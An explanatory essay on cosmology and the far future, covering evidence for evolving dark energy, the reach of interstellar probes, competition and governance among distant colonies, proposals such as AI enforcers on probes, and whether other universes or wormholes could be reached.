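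In 2025 DESI reported results from about 14 million galaxies. Combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, they favoured changing over constant dark energy at 3.1σ, according to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026). If dark energy were constant, a mismatch that large would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. Adding measurements of exploding stars gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which collection the astronomers used. The usual standard for a discovery is 5σ, a chance of less than one in a million.

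The evidence has since become somewhat weaker. Avila, Mena-Fernández and Vincenzi (2025) report in a later note in *Challenges to the cosmological constant model* that a better calibration of the exploding stars behind the 4.2σ result reduced it to about 3σ. In August 2026, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, added a more precise measurement from hydrogen gas, which absorbs some of the light of very distant objects. They found 2.7σ without the exploding-star data and 3.2σ with it. Chance alone would produce results at least that strong about 1 time in 140 and 1 time in 700, respectively.

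Astronomers still disagree about how to interpret this. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) considers the evidence for changing dark energy convincing. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe's expansion may differ from what astronomers expected. But a stronger claim from November 2025, that the expansion is already slowing, has been challenged. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* reports that Phil Wiseman of the University of Southampton and his colleagues traced the claim to a possible misunderstanding and found that the expansion is still speeding up.

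Most of these analyses describe dark energy with a simple formula:

w(a) = w₀ + w_a·(1 − a)

Here w is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, and a is the size of space relative to today. If dark energy is constant, w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0. Avila and colleagues report w₀ = −0.67 and w_a = −1.37 from an earlier survey combined with the Big Bang radiation, before the new calibration. With those values, w rises as space grows. If the formula is extended into the future, the acceleration ends in roughly 2 billion years, and dark energy then fades until matter dominates the expansion again.

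The cosmic event horizon would then disappear. The comoving distance that light can cover would grow as the cube root of time, so the number of reachable galaxies would grow in proportion to time. Avila and colleagues note that travel and signals to galaxies outside the Local Group would remain possible even in the far future.

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would gain less from this than light would. A coasting craft keeps losing speed as space expands, even if the expansion is slowing. Once it is well below light speed, its speed across the comoving grid falls as 1/a², and the total distance it can cover is still finite. Only craft that refuelled along the way could go on indefinitely.

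Ord doubts that even they would gain unlimited resources. Most matter may decay before they arrive, and in a large enough universe they would eventually meet other civilizations on every side. Schilling says some of the new data also allow the expansion to reverse and end in a "Big Crunch", though he calls this possibility remote. A reversal would limit the time available for any journey.

The formula is a convenient summary of past measurements but a poor guide to any of these futures, and Avila and colleagues warn against using it outside the range of those measurements. *ΛCDM* (2025) calls the formula's behaviour surprising, because dark energy would appear suddenly and then fade, around the time that people happen to be here to observe it. DESI has now recorded the light of 47 million galaxies and other distant objects. Exame's *Cientistas encontram possível falha em teoria que explica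 o universo* (2026) reports that new results are due in 2027, and these could establish that dark energy has changed. To know whether the acceleration will end, physicists would also need a theory of what dark energy is, because telescopes can only measure how the universe expanded in the past.

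## Control and competition across interstellar distances

A civilization that spread to other galaxies might remain one agent with many bodies, or it might split into strangers competing for the same matter. Which happens depends largely on how long its messages take to arrive. In a podcast interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Sandberg pointed out that all humans now live within a seventh of a second of one another. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours, even that delay would feel like 40 hours.

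| Signal from Earth to | One-way delay | How long it feels to a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| The Sun | 8.3 minutes | 16 years |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 2.5 trillion years |

A mind running a million times faster than a human one could hardly span the Earth and the Moon. If signals between its parts had to arrive within what felt like a tenth of a second, the parts would have to be within 30 metres of each other, even with signals travelling at the speed of light.

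Thinking more slowly would make the wait for messages feel shorter. To a mind a million times slower than ours, a message from the nearest star would seem to take about two minutes, and one from Andromeda two and a half years. But a faster rival could build a Dyson swarm in a few decades, which the slow mind would experience as about a quarter of an hour.

### Keeping the same goals

Distant colonies could still act together if they all wanted the same things, since each could work out roughly what the others would do. Copying the goals accurately would be comparatively easy. If each probe carried three sets of instructions and followed the majority, copying errors would be rare, and with five sets they would be negligible. Assuming, as before, that errors are independent and that one set in a million goes wrong, a majority of five would fail about once in 10^17 copies. The chance of even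 one faulty probe among 20 billion would then be about one in five million.

Designers could also store the goals in memory that the probe cannot rewrite, but probes with identical goals may still behave differently. A probe has to learn in order to cope with planets its makers never saw, and what it learns affects how it applies its instructions. For example, two probes instructed to protect life may encounter different chemistry and end up using different definitions of life.

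Whether copies compete also depends on how their goal is worded. If every copy wants to increase the matter under *its own* control, even perfect copies are rivals. A goal such as protecting a particular archive doesn't have this problem, because it refers to the same thing in every copy.

Colonies might also change their goals on purpose. An agent normally has reason to protect its goals, but it might accept new ones as part of a bargain, or build successors that care more about expansion because such successors would win races. If people live in the colonies, they will have children and politics, so their goals can't be fixed in the way a machine's might be.

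### What competition at the frontier selects for

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what might happen if colonies do diverge. Each colony grows at a star, then launches "seeds" toward other stars. Colonies choose their own strategies, technology has stopped improving, and whoever lands first keeps the star. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose strategy gives the highest average speed they can sustain:

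maximize D / (D/v + s), provided that R / (C·A) ≥ 1

The first expression is the same edge speed as for filling the Milky Way, where D is the length of each hop, v is the speed of the craft and s is the duration of each stop. R is the amount of resources a colony has available for seeds at the end of its stop, C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive. R/(C·A) is therefore the average number of new colonies that each colony founds.

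Hanson found that at a stable frontier, each colony founds on average exactly one new colony. If flights are 10 light-years long, seeds travel at 80% of light speed and one in a hundred survives, a colony that grows for 50 years and then launches 1,000 seeds founds ten colonies, and its frontier advances at 16% of light speed. A colony that launches 100 seeds after 30 years founds only one, but its frontier advances at 24% of light speed. The slower colonists multiply tenfold in each generation, but the faster ones reach the stars ahead of them first.

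Competition also favours tougher seeds. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the rate at which hazards destroy seeds raises the odds of survival to one in a million. Colonists would then be willing to put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher seed.

In the model, a frontier colony spends all but a very small share of its accumulated capital on seeds. Resources that take too long to exploit stay untouched, at least until slower colonists arrive. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks. He did not model the slower colonists in detail, and he assumed that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled stars. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

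Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that a race would waste much of the universe. Hanson's short flights give selection many generations to work in, while a civilization that launches directly at distant galaxies needs only a few. Speed is certainly expensive. If a civilization makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, their speed is

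v = c·√(1 − f²)

A civilization has to convert 40% of its matter to energy to reach 80% of light speed, 86% to reach 99%, and 96% to reach 99.9%. But dust and radiation set a practical speed limit, beyond which extra energy brings no benefit. The matter needed to reach that limit is tiny compared with what the civilization can then claim.

Sandberg's result removes the need for waste, but rivals could still have an incentive for it. Once they have all reached the speed limit, each could keep launching more probes in the hope that one of its own gets through first, and this could use up any amount of matter.

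He also finds that when two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins, because it can send faster probes to every target. This gives the weaker group a motive to launch early and in secret. But launching too early can also lose the race. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends craft that reach a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years. A weaker group's craft would take 361 years travelling directly, but the group can get there in 214 if it first gathers matter from nearby stars.

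### Arriving second

Rival civilizations in different parts of the universe may start expanding at different times. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers a civilization that sees another one just beginning to expand and immediately starts expanding at the same speed. If their homes are 3 billion light-years apart and both expand at 90% of light speed, the earlier civilization has already covered 2.7 billion light-years of that distance by the time the light from its first expansion reaches the latecomer. The two frontiers meet only 150 million light-years from the latecomer's home.

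The latecomer can still expand in other directions. The table applies Olson's formula to this case, using the density of galaxies implied by Ord's count.

| Speed of both civilizations | Latecomer's galaxies with no rival | Latecomer's galaxies with the rival | Share it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 2.6 billion | 0.9 billion | 35% |
| 75% of c | 8.7 billion | 1.4 billion | 16% |
| 90% of c | 15 billion | 1 billion | 6% |
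| 99% of c | 20 billion | 0.1 billion | 0.6% |

Better engines help the latecomer up to about 75% of light speed, even though its rival has them too. Above that, the latecomer loses more from the rival's head start than it gains from the extra speed. Distance from the rival gives the latecomer surprisingly little protection. Over a wide range of speeds, moving the rival from just outside our supercluster to 8 billion light-years away changes the latecomer's final volume by less than a factor of two.

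Two earlier civilizations can trap a latecomer, so that it runs into one of them whichever way it expands. If both are 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this happens at expansion speeds above 76% of the speed of light. If they are on opposite sides of the sky, the threshold is 29%.

Olson calls these best cases because the latecomer sees its rivals at the earliest possible moment and meets nobody else. He also assumes that civilizations neither share galaxies nor fight over them. According to Sandberg, an owner might keep what it holds because it could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a loss. This would not deter an invader that wanted something other than resources.

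A latecomer would also need luck to see a fast rival coming. If we ignore the expansion of space, a frontier that starts 3 billion light-years away and moves at 99% of light speed arrives only about 30 million years after its first light. Seeing no rivals is therefore weak evidence against a race, though it gives no reason to think that a few years' delay would matter.

### What space law covers

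The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main law on ownership in space, forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. It bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit and military bases from celestial bodies, and it makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Any country can withdraw on a year's notice.

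The treaty does not clearly settle whether a company that mines an asteroid owns the metal, and it does not mention machines that copy themselves. If a private probe turned an asteroid into more probes, the asteroid would be gone even though no country had claimed it.

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue that the space institutions that developed during the Cold War no longer work effectively. *Space Citizen* is less critical, arguing that these institutions date from a time when states were the main actors in space but are still worth building on.

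### Proposals for settlement after advanced AI

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) predicts that the default rule will be "seizers keepers", under which whichever country or company grabs resources first holds them indefinitely. Nearly all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth, so a country with a temporary technological lead could make its advantage permanent by capturing that energy, without fighting a war.

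The essay suggests delaying large-scale settlement, perhaps through agreements that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New laws or treaties could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. The essay leaves open who should eventually own the stars. Dividing them equally among everyone alive would not settle what future generations and digital minds should get, and some people may not want a star at all.

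Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a superintelligent enforcer on every probe, because punishing offenders from a distance would be hopeless. If someone conquered a settled galaxy as far away as Andromeda, the news would take 2.5 million years to arrive, and a force travelling at 80% of light speed would need another 3.1 million to get there. The enforcer would stay more powerful than the colony around it, stop new probes from leaving without a copy of itself, and prevent wasteful races, attempts to destroy the universe and the creation of suffering on an enormous scale. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

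The idea comes from a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought acknowledges that a bug shared by every enforcer could ruin every colony, and that using many designs would make it more likely that at least one is flawed. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea if nobody can guarantee that the enforcers would follow their narrow rules.

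Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the rules that enforcers follow. But signals take about 2.5 million years to travel between Earth and Andromeda, so if Andromeda had a vote, Earth would wait five million years for the result, and Andromeda would learn it 2.5 million years later. Anyone who could forge an update would also control the enforcers.

### Agreeing early

The best reason to agree on ground rules before launch is that enforcement gets much harder afterwards. Sandberg reaches this conclusion despite his doubts about waste, warning that bad rules, or none, could lead to major losses once distant groups can no longer coordinate. His largest estimate, a factor of 10^30, depends on the gain from waiting for a colder universe. Bennett and colleagues dispute that gain, but conflict could cause serious losses even without it.

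*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that if physics allows one colony to destroy a whole galaxy, more independent colonies mean more chances for one of them to do it. Suppose each of 100 billion settled systems had a one in a trillion chance of destroying the galaxy in any century. The galaxy would then face a risk of about 10% per century, and about 63% over a thousand years. No weapon that could destroy a galaxy is known to be possible, and the argument fails if none is.

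An essay in Nautilus also concludes that colonizing space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the writer Phil Torres, rejects this kind of scenario, in which colonies live in permanent fear of one another, and argues that delay is itself a serious risk. A short delay is easier to defend than a ban, since a civilization without rivals could wait even a thousand years and still reach almost as much of space.

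Early rules might also preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote them. Forethought therefore favours rules that expire unless governments renew them, and cites Intelsat, the international satellite organization, as an example. Its founders began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the organization. Temporary rules work on Earth, where the parties can meet again, but they would be a poor way to govern probes that had already left.

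Rules made now may also have little force later. Carson Ezell, who works on space governance, concedes that specific regulations written before advanced AI might not matter very much, though he expects parts of the framework to survive. 80,000 Hours warns in *Space governance* that an ungoverned rush into space would make later agreement harder, but that a long delay might require more international cooperation than is achievable.

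Enforcing a delay would be easiest against large projects. Nobody could hide a Dyson swarm or a launch track as long as Mercury's distance from the Sun, but a small, slow probe might leave unnoticed. If it had a century's head start at 1% of light speed, a pursuer at 10% could catch it in about 11 years, provided someone knew where to look. A probe at 80% of light speed with the same head start would stay ahead of a pursuer at 99% for about 420 years, passing many stars in that time. If both flew at the highest speed that interstellar dust allows, the pursuer would never catch up.

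## Whether other universes could be reached

As long as dark energy stays constant, no probe that leaves Earth can reach anything beyond the cosmic event horizon. Some writers expect civilizations to leave this universe instead, as in Smart's transcension hypothesis. Whether that makes sense depends on which kind of multiverse they mean, because physicists use the word for at least four different things.

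| Kind of "universe" | Is there a route for a traveller? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of our own space beyond the cosmic event horizon | Yes, through ordinary space | The speed of light and the accelerating expansion |
| Other regions in eternal inflation | Only one that runs backwards in time | The speed of light |
| Branches in the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics | No, since they lie in no direction and at no distance | The linearity of quantum mechanics |
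| Universes made on purpose | At most for a moment, inside a black hole | Singularity theorems and tiny odds |

### Regions of space that are out of reach

Space beyond the cosmic horizon is a separate "universe" only in the sense that nobody here can ever affect it. Travel there is well defined, but it would require moving faster than light unless dark energy fades.

Most cosmologists think a burst of extremely fast expansion, called inflation, came before the hot Big Bang. A field called the inflaton drove it, and it stopped wherever the field's energy turned into hot particles. Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues (2000) explain in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* why it need not stop everywhere. In eternal inflation, random quantum jumps keep the field's energy high in a few places, and those places grow so fast that the total inflating volume keeps increasing.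 Regions where inflation has ended keep forming within it. Ours would be one of them, and each can contain infinitely many galaxies.

The edge of our region is the Big Bang itself, so crossing it would require travelling back in time, which even light can't do. Garriga and colleagues mention one possible exception, a strange form of matter in which sound outruns light. But the sound would have to cross the inflating space between regions, and the expansion could stretch it until a single oscillation took longer than the lifetime of a star. Any physics that has experimental support therefore forbids travel between existing regions, and Guth, in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, counts the other regions as unobservable.

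### Signals between quantum branches

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch. The branches share the same space, so travelling through space would not lead from one to another. That leaves the question of whether a signal could pass between them.

Suppose that A and B are two branches and that the complete state is aA + bB, where a and b are numbers that set the weight of each. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that if U stands for everything that happens over some period, then

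U(aA + bB) = a·U(A) + b·U(B)

The term for branch A contains nothing about branch B, so A develops exactly as if B did not exist, whatever experimenters do in B. Two branches can combine and interfere, as they do in experiments with single particles. After an ordinary measurement, though, air molecules and light carry away so many records of the result that nobody could bring the branches back together.

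In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed a slightly nonlinear theory as an alternative to test quantum mechanics against. Other physicists soon found that it would allow instant signals between distant particles. Polchinski (1991), in *Weinberg's nonlinear quantum mechanics and the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paradox*, worked out what form a nonlinear theory must take to forbid those signals, and found that any such theory would allow signals between branches. He called this an "Everett phone", after Hugh Everett, who originated the many-worlds interpretation.

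*Unitarity and Causality in Generalized Quantum Mechanics for Non-Chronal Spacetimes* describes his example. An experimenter measures the spin of an ion. If the result is "up", she does nothing and measures again later. If it is "down", she either flips the spin or leaves it alone. In the nonlinear theory, the odds for the second measurement in the "up" branch depend on what she did in the "down" branch, so she can send a message from the "down" branch to herself in the "up" branch.

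Mielnik argues in a comment on Polchinski's paper that the remedy fails and that nonlinear theories would still allow signals faster than light. Polchinski himself, quoted in *Causality Violation and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2014), expected the effect to be very weak because the universe has already split into an enormous number of branches. After 200 equal two-way splits, a branch's amplitude, the number that sets its weight, has fallen to about 10^-30. Experiments have also found no sign of nonlinearity. Quantum mechanics as tested so far forbids signals between branches, and they would become possible only if the theory turned out to be wrong in a particular way.

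A preprint from September 2026 disputes this. Violaris (2026), in *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches*, claims that ordinary linear quantum mechanics allows messages if someone outside has complete control over the people who exchange them. Her procedure uses an old thought experiment in which a physicist, Wigner, has a friend in a sealed laboratory:

1. The friend measures a particle and splits into two versions, who enter rooms labelled 0 and 1.
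2. Each version thinks of a message and writes it on paper.
3. Wigner runs the laboratory backwards to the moment when the friend entered the room, leaving only the paper as it is.
4. The two versions now differ only in the measurement result and the room, apart from the paper. Wigner swaps these and again leaves the paper alone.
5. He runs the laboratory forwards. Each version remembers writing her own message, but finds the other's on the paper.

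Wigner never needs to know what the messages are. Violaris proves that no single operation would work for every pair of messages, so Wigner could not simply exchange the two papers.

The mathematics is sound, but it is doubtful whether anything crosses between branches. The paper written in room 0 stays where it is, while Wigner turns the person beside it into the version from room 1, who remembers writing something else. Because the procedure is linear, he would get the same result in that branch even if the other had never existed. Violaris acknowledges that the procedure can be described as changing the friends into each other, and leaves the choice of description to philosophers of identity.

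Her procedure also works only on branches that Wigner has kept sealed since they split. Existing quantum computers could probably run a toy version with six quantum bits, but to do the same with a person, Wigner would have to reverse every particle in the room. If a branch split from ours yesterday, some of the light that recorded the difference has already left the solar system and nobody can catch it, so a civilization could not use this method to visit a world where history had gone differently.

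### What it takes to make a universe

A baby universe is a region of space that inflates into a universe of its own and pinches off from its parent. To start one, a civilization would need a bubble of "false vacuum", a state whose energy density stays the same when it expands. Guth, in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, explains its behaviour with a piston. If someone pulls the piston out and enlarges a chamber of false vacuum, the chamber contains more energy than before, and that energy must come from the pulling. The false vacuum therefore resists, which means that it has a negative pressure:

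p = −ρc²

In general relativity, gravity slows the expansion of space in proportion to ρ + 3p/c², where ρ is the mass density and p is the pressure. For false vacuum this sum is −2ρ, so gravity pushes outwards and the region grows exponentially. In Guth's typical figures, it expands by a factor of 10^25, about 83 doublings, in 10^-32 seconds.

Creating a new universe would take surprisingly little material. Guth estimates about 10 kilograms, and Linde, in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, about 100 kilograms for a similar kind of inflation. At the highest energies that physicists consider, less than a tenth of a milligram would be enough. The rest of the new universe's matter would come from its expansion, because the negative energy of gravity balances the positive energy of the particles. Compressing the initial material would be much harder than obtaining it, since Guth's bubble is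 10^-24 centimetres across and roughly 10^60 times as dense as an atomic nucleus.

### The singularity obstacle

Even with unlimited skill at compression, the maker runs into a theorem. Farhi and Guth (1987), in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory*, considered a spherical bubble of false vacuum in otherwise empty space. They assumed the null energy condition, which for simple kinds of matter is

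ρc² + p ≥ 0

Nearly all matter satisfies the null energy condition, at least when quantum effects are negligible. False vacuum just satisfies it, because its energy density and pressure add up to exactly zero. Farhi and Guth proved that, under this condition, any false-vacuum bubble that grows beyond a critical size must have started from a singularity.

The proof uses a theorem by Penrose, which shows that once matter has collapsed so far that even light heading outwards converges, a singularity must follow. The theorem also works with time reversed: a bubble large enough to inflate expands so fast that even light heading inwards spreads apart, so a singularity must have come before. The singularities inside ordinary black holes can't serve as this initial singularity, because they lie in the future of everything that falls in. Guth remarks that no initial singularities seem to be available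 today.

The proof rules out this route as long as its assumptions hold. Farhi and Guth could not extend it to bubbles that are not spherical, though Guth suspects this reflects their own limitations. Quantum effects can also violate the energy condition that the proof assumes.

### Tunnelling

Farhi, Guven and Guth (1990), in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory*, used quantum mechanics to look for a way around the theorem. The radius of a bubble behaves like the position of a ball on a track with a hill in the middle. A bubble below the critical mass can start without a singularity, but it grows only briefly before collapsing, like a ball that rolls partway up the hill and back down. In quantum mechanics, a ball with too little energy to cross the hill has a small chance of appearing on the far side, which physicists call tunnelling. A bubble that tunnelled would keep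 the same mass but suddenly be large enough to inflate.

In the calculation, the geometry that should link the small bubble to the large one turned out not to be a proper space, so the three physicists had to invent an object they called a "pseudomanifold" and conjecture that it gave the right probability of tunnelling. Guth reports that a second group, which included Polchinski, got the same answer by another method. He thinks the results strongly suggest that tunnelling is possible in principle, but do not settle the question.

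If it is, it almost never happens. Garriga and colleagues give the probability as roughly

P = exp(−C/H²)

where C is close to 1 and H is the expansion rate inside the new universe, in units where 1 is the highest rate that present theories can describe (the Planck scale). For a typical H of 10^-7, the odds are one in a number with 43 trillion digits. Guth writes that for laboratory purposes such a probability "must be considered equivalent to zero".

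A civilization would also have trouble making the first bubble. According to *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?*, the bubble would collapse as soon as it formed, leaving almost no time for tunnelling. A magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, might be a better starting point because it could be stable, but nobody has found one. Linde points out that heat is the only known way to produce false vacuum, and that in realistic models the hot gas has far more energy than the vacuum, which changes how the bubble behaves.

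Linde estimated the best possible odds for a laboratory that uses heat:

P = exp(−Cπ²/λ^(3/4))

Here λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself, and C is again close to 1. If λ is 1, the chance is about 1 in 20,000 per attempt, at a temperature near 10^32 degrees. The hottest matter physicists have made in accelerators reached about 5 × 10^12 degrees. If λ is 10^-12, the value that Guth says simple models of inflation need, the exponent is about minus ten billion. Linde notes that a universe with several fields could have both a strong and a weak one, so the better odds remain possible, but he warns that his method is rough and may give only an upper limit.

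Universe creation by tunnelling is therefore unknown in principle, and hopelessly impractical at the energies Guth considered.

### What the maker would see

If an attempt succeeds, the bubble becomes an enormous expanding universe as seen from the inside but is a tiny black hole as seen from the outside. Both descriptions can be true because the bubble grows by producing new space, not by pushing into the space around it. The connection then closes, and the new universe has no further contact with the old one.

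By Hawking's formula for the evaporation of black holes, a 10-kilogram black hole would disappear in less than a trillionth of a second and release as much energy as about 200 million tonnes of TNT. Its maker could not be sure of having created a new universe, since Garriga and colleagues note that a black hole forms whether or not there is one inside it. *Child Universes in the Laboratory* (Ansoldi and Guendelman, 2006) lists the detection of such universes among the open problems.

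Nobody could enter a newly created universe. Linde explains that it is microscopic and extremely dense at first, and by the time it is habitable it has separated from ours. It can't supply its makers with energy, because that would violate energy conservation. He considered writing a message on the initial bubble, but inflation would stretch the message so much that the inhabitants would live for billions of billions of years "in a corner of one letter".

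Linde found one possible exception. The vacuum may have many stable states, each with its own particle masses and forces. A maker who could choose the state of the new universe could encode a message in its laws of physics, for physicists there to read. He asked, not very seriously, whether the odd values of our universe's physical constants mean that a "physicist hacker" made it.

The message could not be long. By an often-quoted estimate, string theory allows 10^500 vacuum states, so choosing one conveys log₂(10^500), or about 1,660 bits, enough for some 200 typed characters. Garriga and colleagues doubt whether a new universe's constants can differ from its parent's at all, or whether anyone could control them. The physicists Hsu and Zee suggested in 2006 that our universe's maker might have left a message in the radiation from the Big Bang, but *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026)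 reports that Hippke rebutted the idea in 2020.

### Passing knowledge to a later universe

Garriga and colleagues asked whether a civilization could at least leave something behind. Every star dies, and they think no civilization can live forever on what remains. But if dark energy is constant, new inflating bubbles will occasionally appear in our own region by chance, and new galaxies will form in each. A civilization could put its records in a very durable container, launch it and hope that one of these bubbles engulfs it.

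Black holes also appear by chance in such a universe, more often by a factor of about exp(10^122), so nearly every container would end up in one. To expect even one to avoid this, a civilization would have to launch more than exp(10^122) containers, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

The alternative is to make the new universe deliberately, with the container at the centre of the collapse. The container then has to be small enough for inflation not to tear it apart, which limits how much information it can hold:

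I = 1/(12H²)

With H at 10^-7 this is about 10^13 units, a thousand times as much as the human genome and a hundredth of the books in the Library of Congress. A higher H improves the odds of making the universe but shrinks the message. Combining this formula with the one for tunnelling gives P = exp(−12CI), so if C is 1, each additional bit makes success about 4,000 times less likely. If a civilization could make one attempt for every atom in the observable universe, it could expect to get about 22 bits through, less than three typed characters. (The formulas are unreliable for such a short message, because H would have to be close to the Planck scale.)

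Garriga and colleagues see hope only in negative energy, which would break the energy condition and make tunnelling unnecessary. In the same units, the maker would need a negative energy density of about H² for a time of 1/H. Known limits on quantum fields allow at most H⁴ for that long, so H would have to be at least 1, and the container could then hold less than one bit. But physicists have proved those limits only for fields that do not interact, and two metal plates close together seem to have a small negative energy between them permanently. Garriga and colleagues end this part of their argument by calling for more funding for negative-energy research.

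That loophole may be closed. *The Generalized Second Law implies a Quantum Singularity Theorem* (2010) argues that a theorem like Penrose's survives even when quantum effects break the energy condition. The theorem assumes instead that the total entropy of matter and black holes never decreases. Most physicists expect this to be true, though nobody has proved it for a complete theory of quantum gravity.

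If containers can be sent into other universes, a chain of civilizations could continue forever, provided that p·N is greater than 1, where N is the average number of containers each civilization sends and p is the chance that a container starts a civilization that does the same. Because only a finite number of messages are possible, the message that leads its recipients to send the largest number of successful containers would eventually crowd out the rest, whether or not it contained anything worth knowing.

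### Wormholes

A wormhole is a tunnel through spacetime with two mouths in different places, or perhaps in different universes. In 1988, Morris and Thorne described a class of wormholes that a human could cross in principle. Their paper, *Wormholes in spacetime and their use for interstellar travel*, uses this kind of travel, which features in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, to teach general relativity.

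The difficulty with a wormhole is keeping it open. Light rays that enter one mouth draw together as the tunnel narrows and must spread apart again on the way out. Ordinary matter only focuses light, so spreading the rays requires negative energy in the throat. In *Quantum Field Theory Constrains Traversable Wormhole Geometries*, Ford and Roman applied the quantum limits on negative energy to wormholes. They found that the negative energy would typically have to be confined to a band many orders of magnitude thinner than the throat is wide, and concluded that large wormholes are very improbable.

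*Traversable wormholes in four dimensions* (Maldacena, Milekhin and Popov, 2018) describes a microscopic wormhole that links two magnetically charged black holes. It gets its negative energy from known kinds of particles circulating through it, in the same way as the metal plates do. *Traversable wormholes in Einstein-Dirac-Maxwell theory* (2020) claims a solution with no exotic matter, but its introduction states that a traversable wormhole must violate the energy condition, so the particles in its solution would have to violate it.

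*Humanly traversable wormholes* (Maldacena and Milekhin, 2020) describes a wormhole big enough for people, assuming a hidden family of particles that affects ours only through gravity. A traveller could cross the galaxy in less than a second by their own clock, but the trip would take tens of thousands of years for everyone outside, and light sent through ordinary space would still arrive first. The wormhole's throat would need a radius of more than 10,000 kilometres, or tidal forces would kill the traveller. By the paper's mass formula, each mouth would then weigh nearly 7,000 times as much as the Sun. Too heavy a ship would make the wormhole collapse.

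Slow wormholes of this kind break no known physical law, but nobody knows whether the hidden particles exist. Fast wormholes, which would get a traveler to the destination before light moving through ordinary space, are impossible if the averaged energy along a light ray can never be negative. According to *Traversable Wormholes and Classical Scalar Fields* (2015), several plausible mechanisms might get around this restriction, but nobody knows whether any of them is physically possible.

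In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that intelligence will spread through the whole universe, at a rate that depends on whether the speed of light is an absolute limit. He offered wormholes as one possible way past that limit. He also suggested that if the speed of light has changed even slightly over time, engineers might learn to magnify the change, but measurements have not confirmed any. He presented all this as a possibility, which makes it hard to refute. But the best evidence from physics since then points the other way, because none of the wormholes that theorists understand best would allow travel faster than light.

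Even a fast wormhole might not extend a civilization's reach. If the civilization builds both mouths at home, it has to carry one to the destination at less than the speed of light, and that mouth can never get beyond the cosmic event horizon. Travellers could then visit distant galaxies more quickly, but only the same 20 billion they could reach without the wormhole, unless a natural mouth already existed farther away.

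## Whether the spread would change the universe itself

A civilization that cannot leave this universe might still change how the universe behaves. Cosmologists describe the universe as a whole with a few averages, such as how much matter and radiation a typical region contains and how fast space is expanding. Strictly speaking, machines spreading through the galaxies would be a cosmological event only if they changed those averages.

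Changing a single galaxy, even the whole Milky Way, would hardly affect the universe's average properties, so the spread would first have to cover a much larger region. The nearby universe is uneven, with clusters of galaxies and large gaps between them. Olson estimates that it becomes uniform at a scale of about 250 million light-years, and Ord counts roughly 10,000 galaxies in a region that wide.

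The spread would also have to change a term in the equations for the universe's contents or expansion. One of these equations gives the acceleration of the expansion:

ä/a = Λc²/3 − (4πG/3)·(ρ + 3p/c²)

Here a is the size of space and ä is its acceleration. Λ is the cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy, and ρ and p are the average density and pressure of matter and radiation. Matter has almost no pressure, so the second bracket is ρ. Radiation has a pressure of ρc²/3, so the bracket is 2ρ. Turning matter into radiation therefore doubles its braking effect on the expansion. The extra braking fades because when space doubles in size, the density of matter falls by a factor of 8 and that of radiation by a factor of 16.

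Rearranging matter has no such effect, because a tonne of computers has the same gravity as a tonne of rock. A civilization could dismantle every planet within reach without changing the equation.

An event's importance to people does not determine whether it is cosmological. The Sun will destroy the Earth within several billion years, which would be a catastrophe for anyone still living here but is an ordinary event in the life of a star. By contrast, a change of one part in a thousand in the size of the universe would be a cosmological event even if nobody noticed it.

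### Kurzweil's waking universe

Kurzweil divides history into six epochs in the first chapter of his 2005 book, published online as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005). They are physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and "The Universe Wakes Up". In the last epoch, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes matter and energy to compute as well as physics allows. In a video for Big Think, he described this epoch as the time "when we go out into the rest of the universe".

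Physically, the claim that the universe will "wake up" means that a civilization will reach a great deal of matter and turn it into computers. "Waking up" also seems to imply that the computers will have minds, but the equations for the universe's expansion don't depend on whether matter is conscious. The sixth epoch could be complete without changing that expansion at all.

Running the computers might add to the radiation in the universe, depending on their source of power. If they run on starlight, they absorb visible light and emit the same energy as infrared, so the total is about what it would have been without them. They would add to it only by releasing energy that would otherwise have remained in matter.

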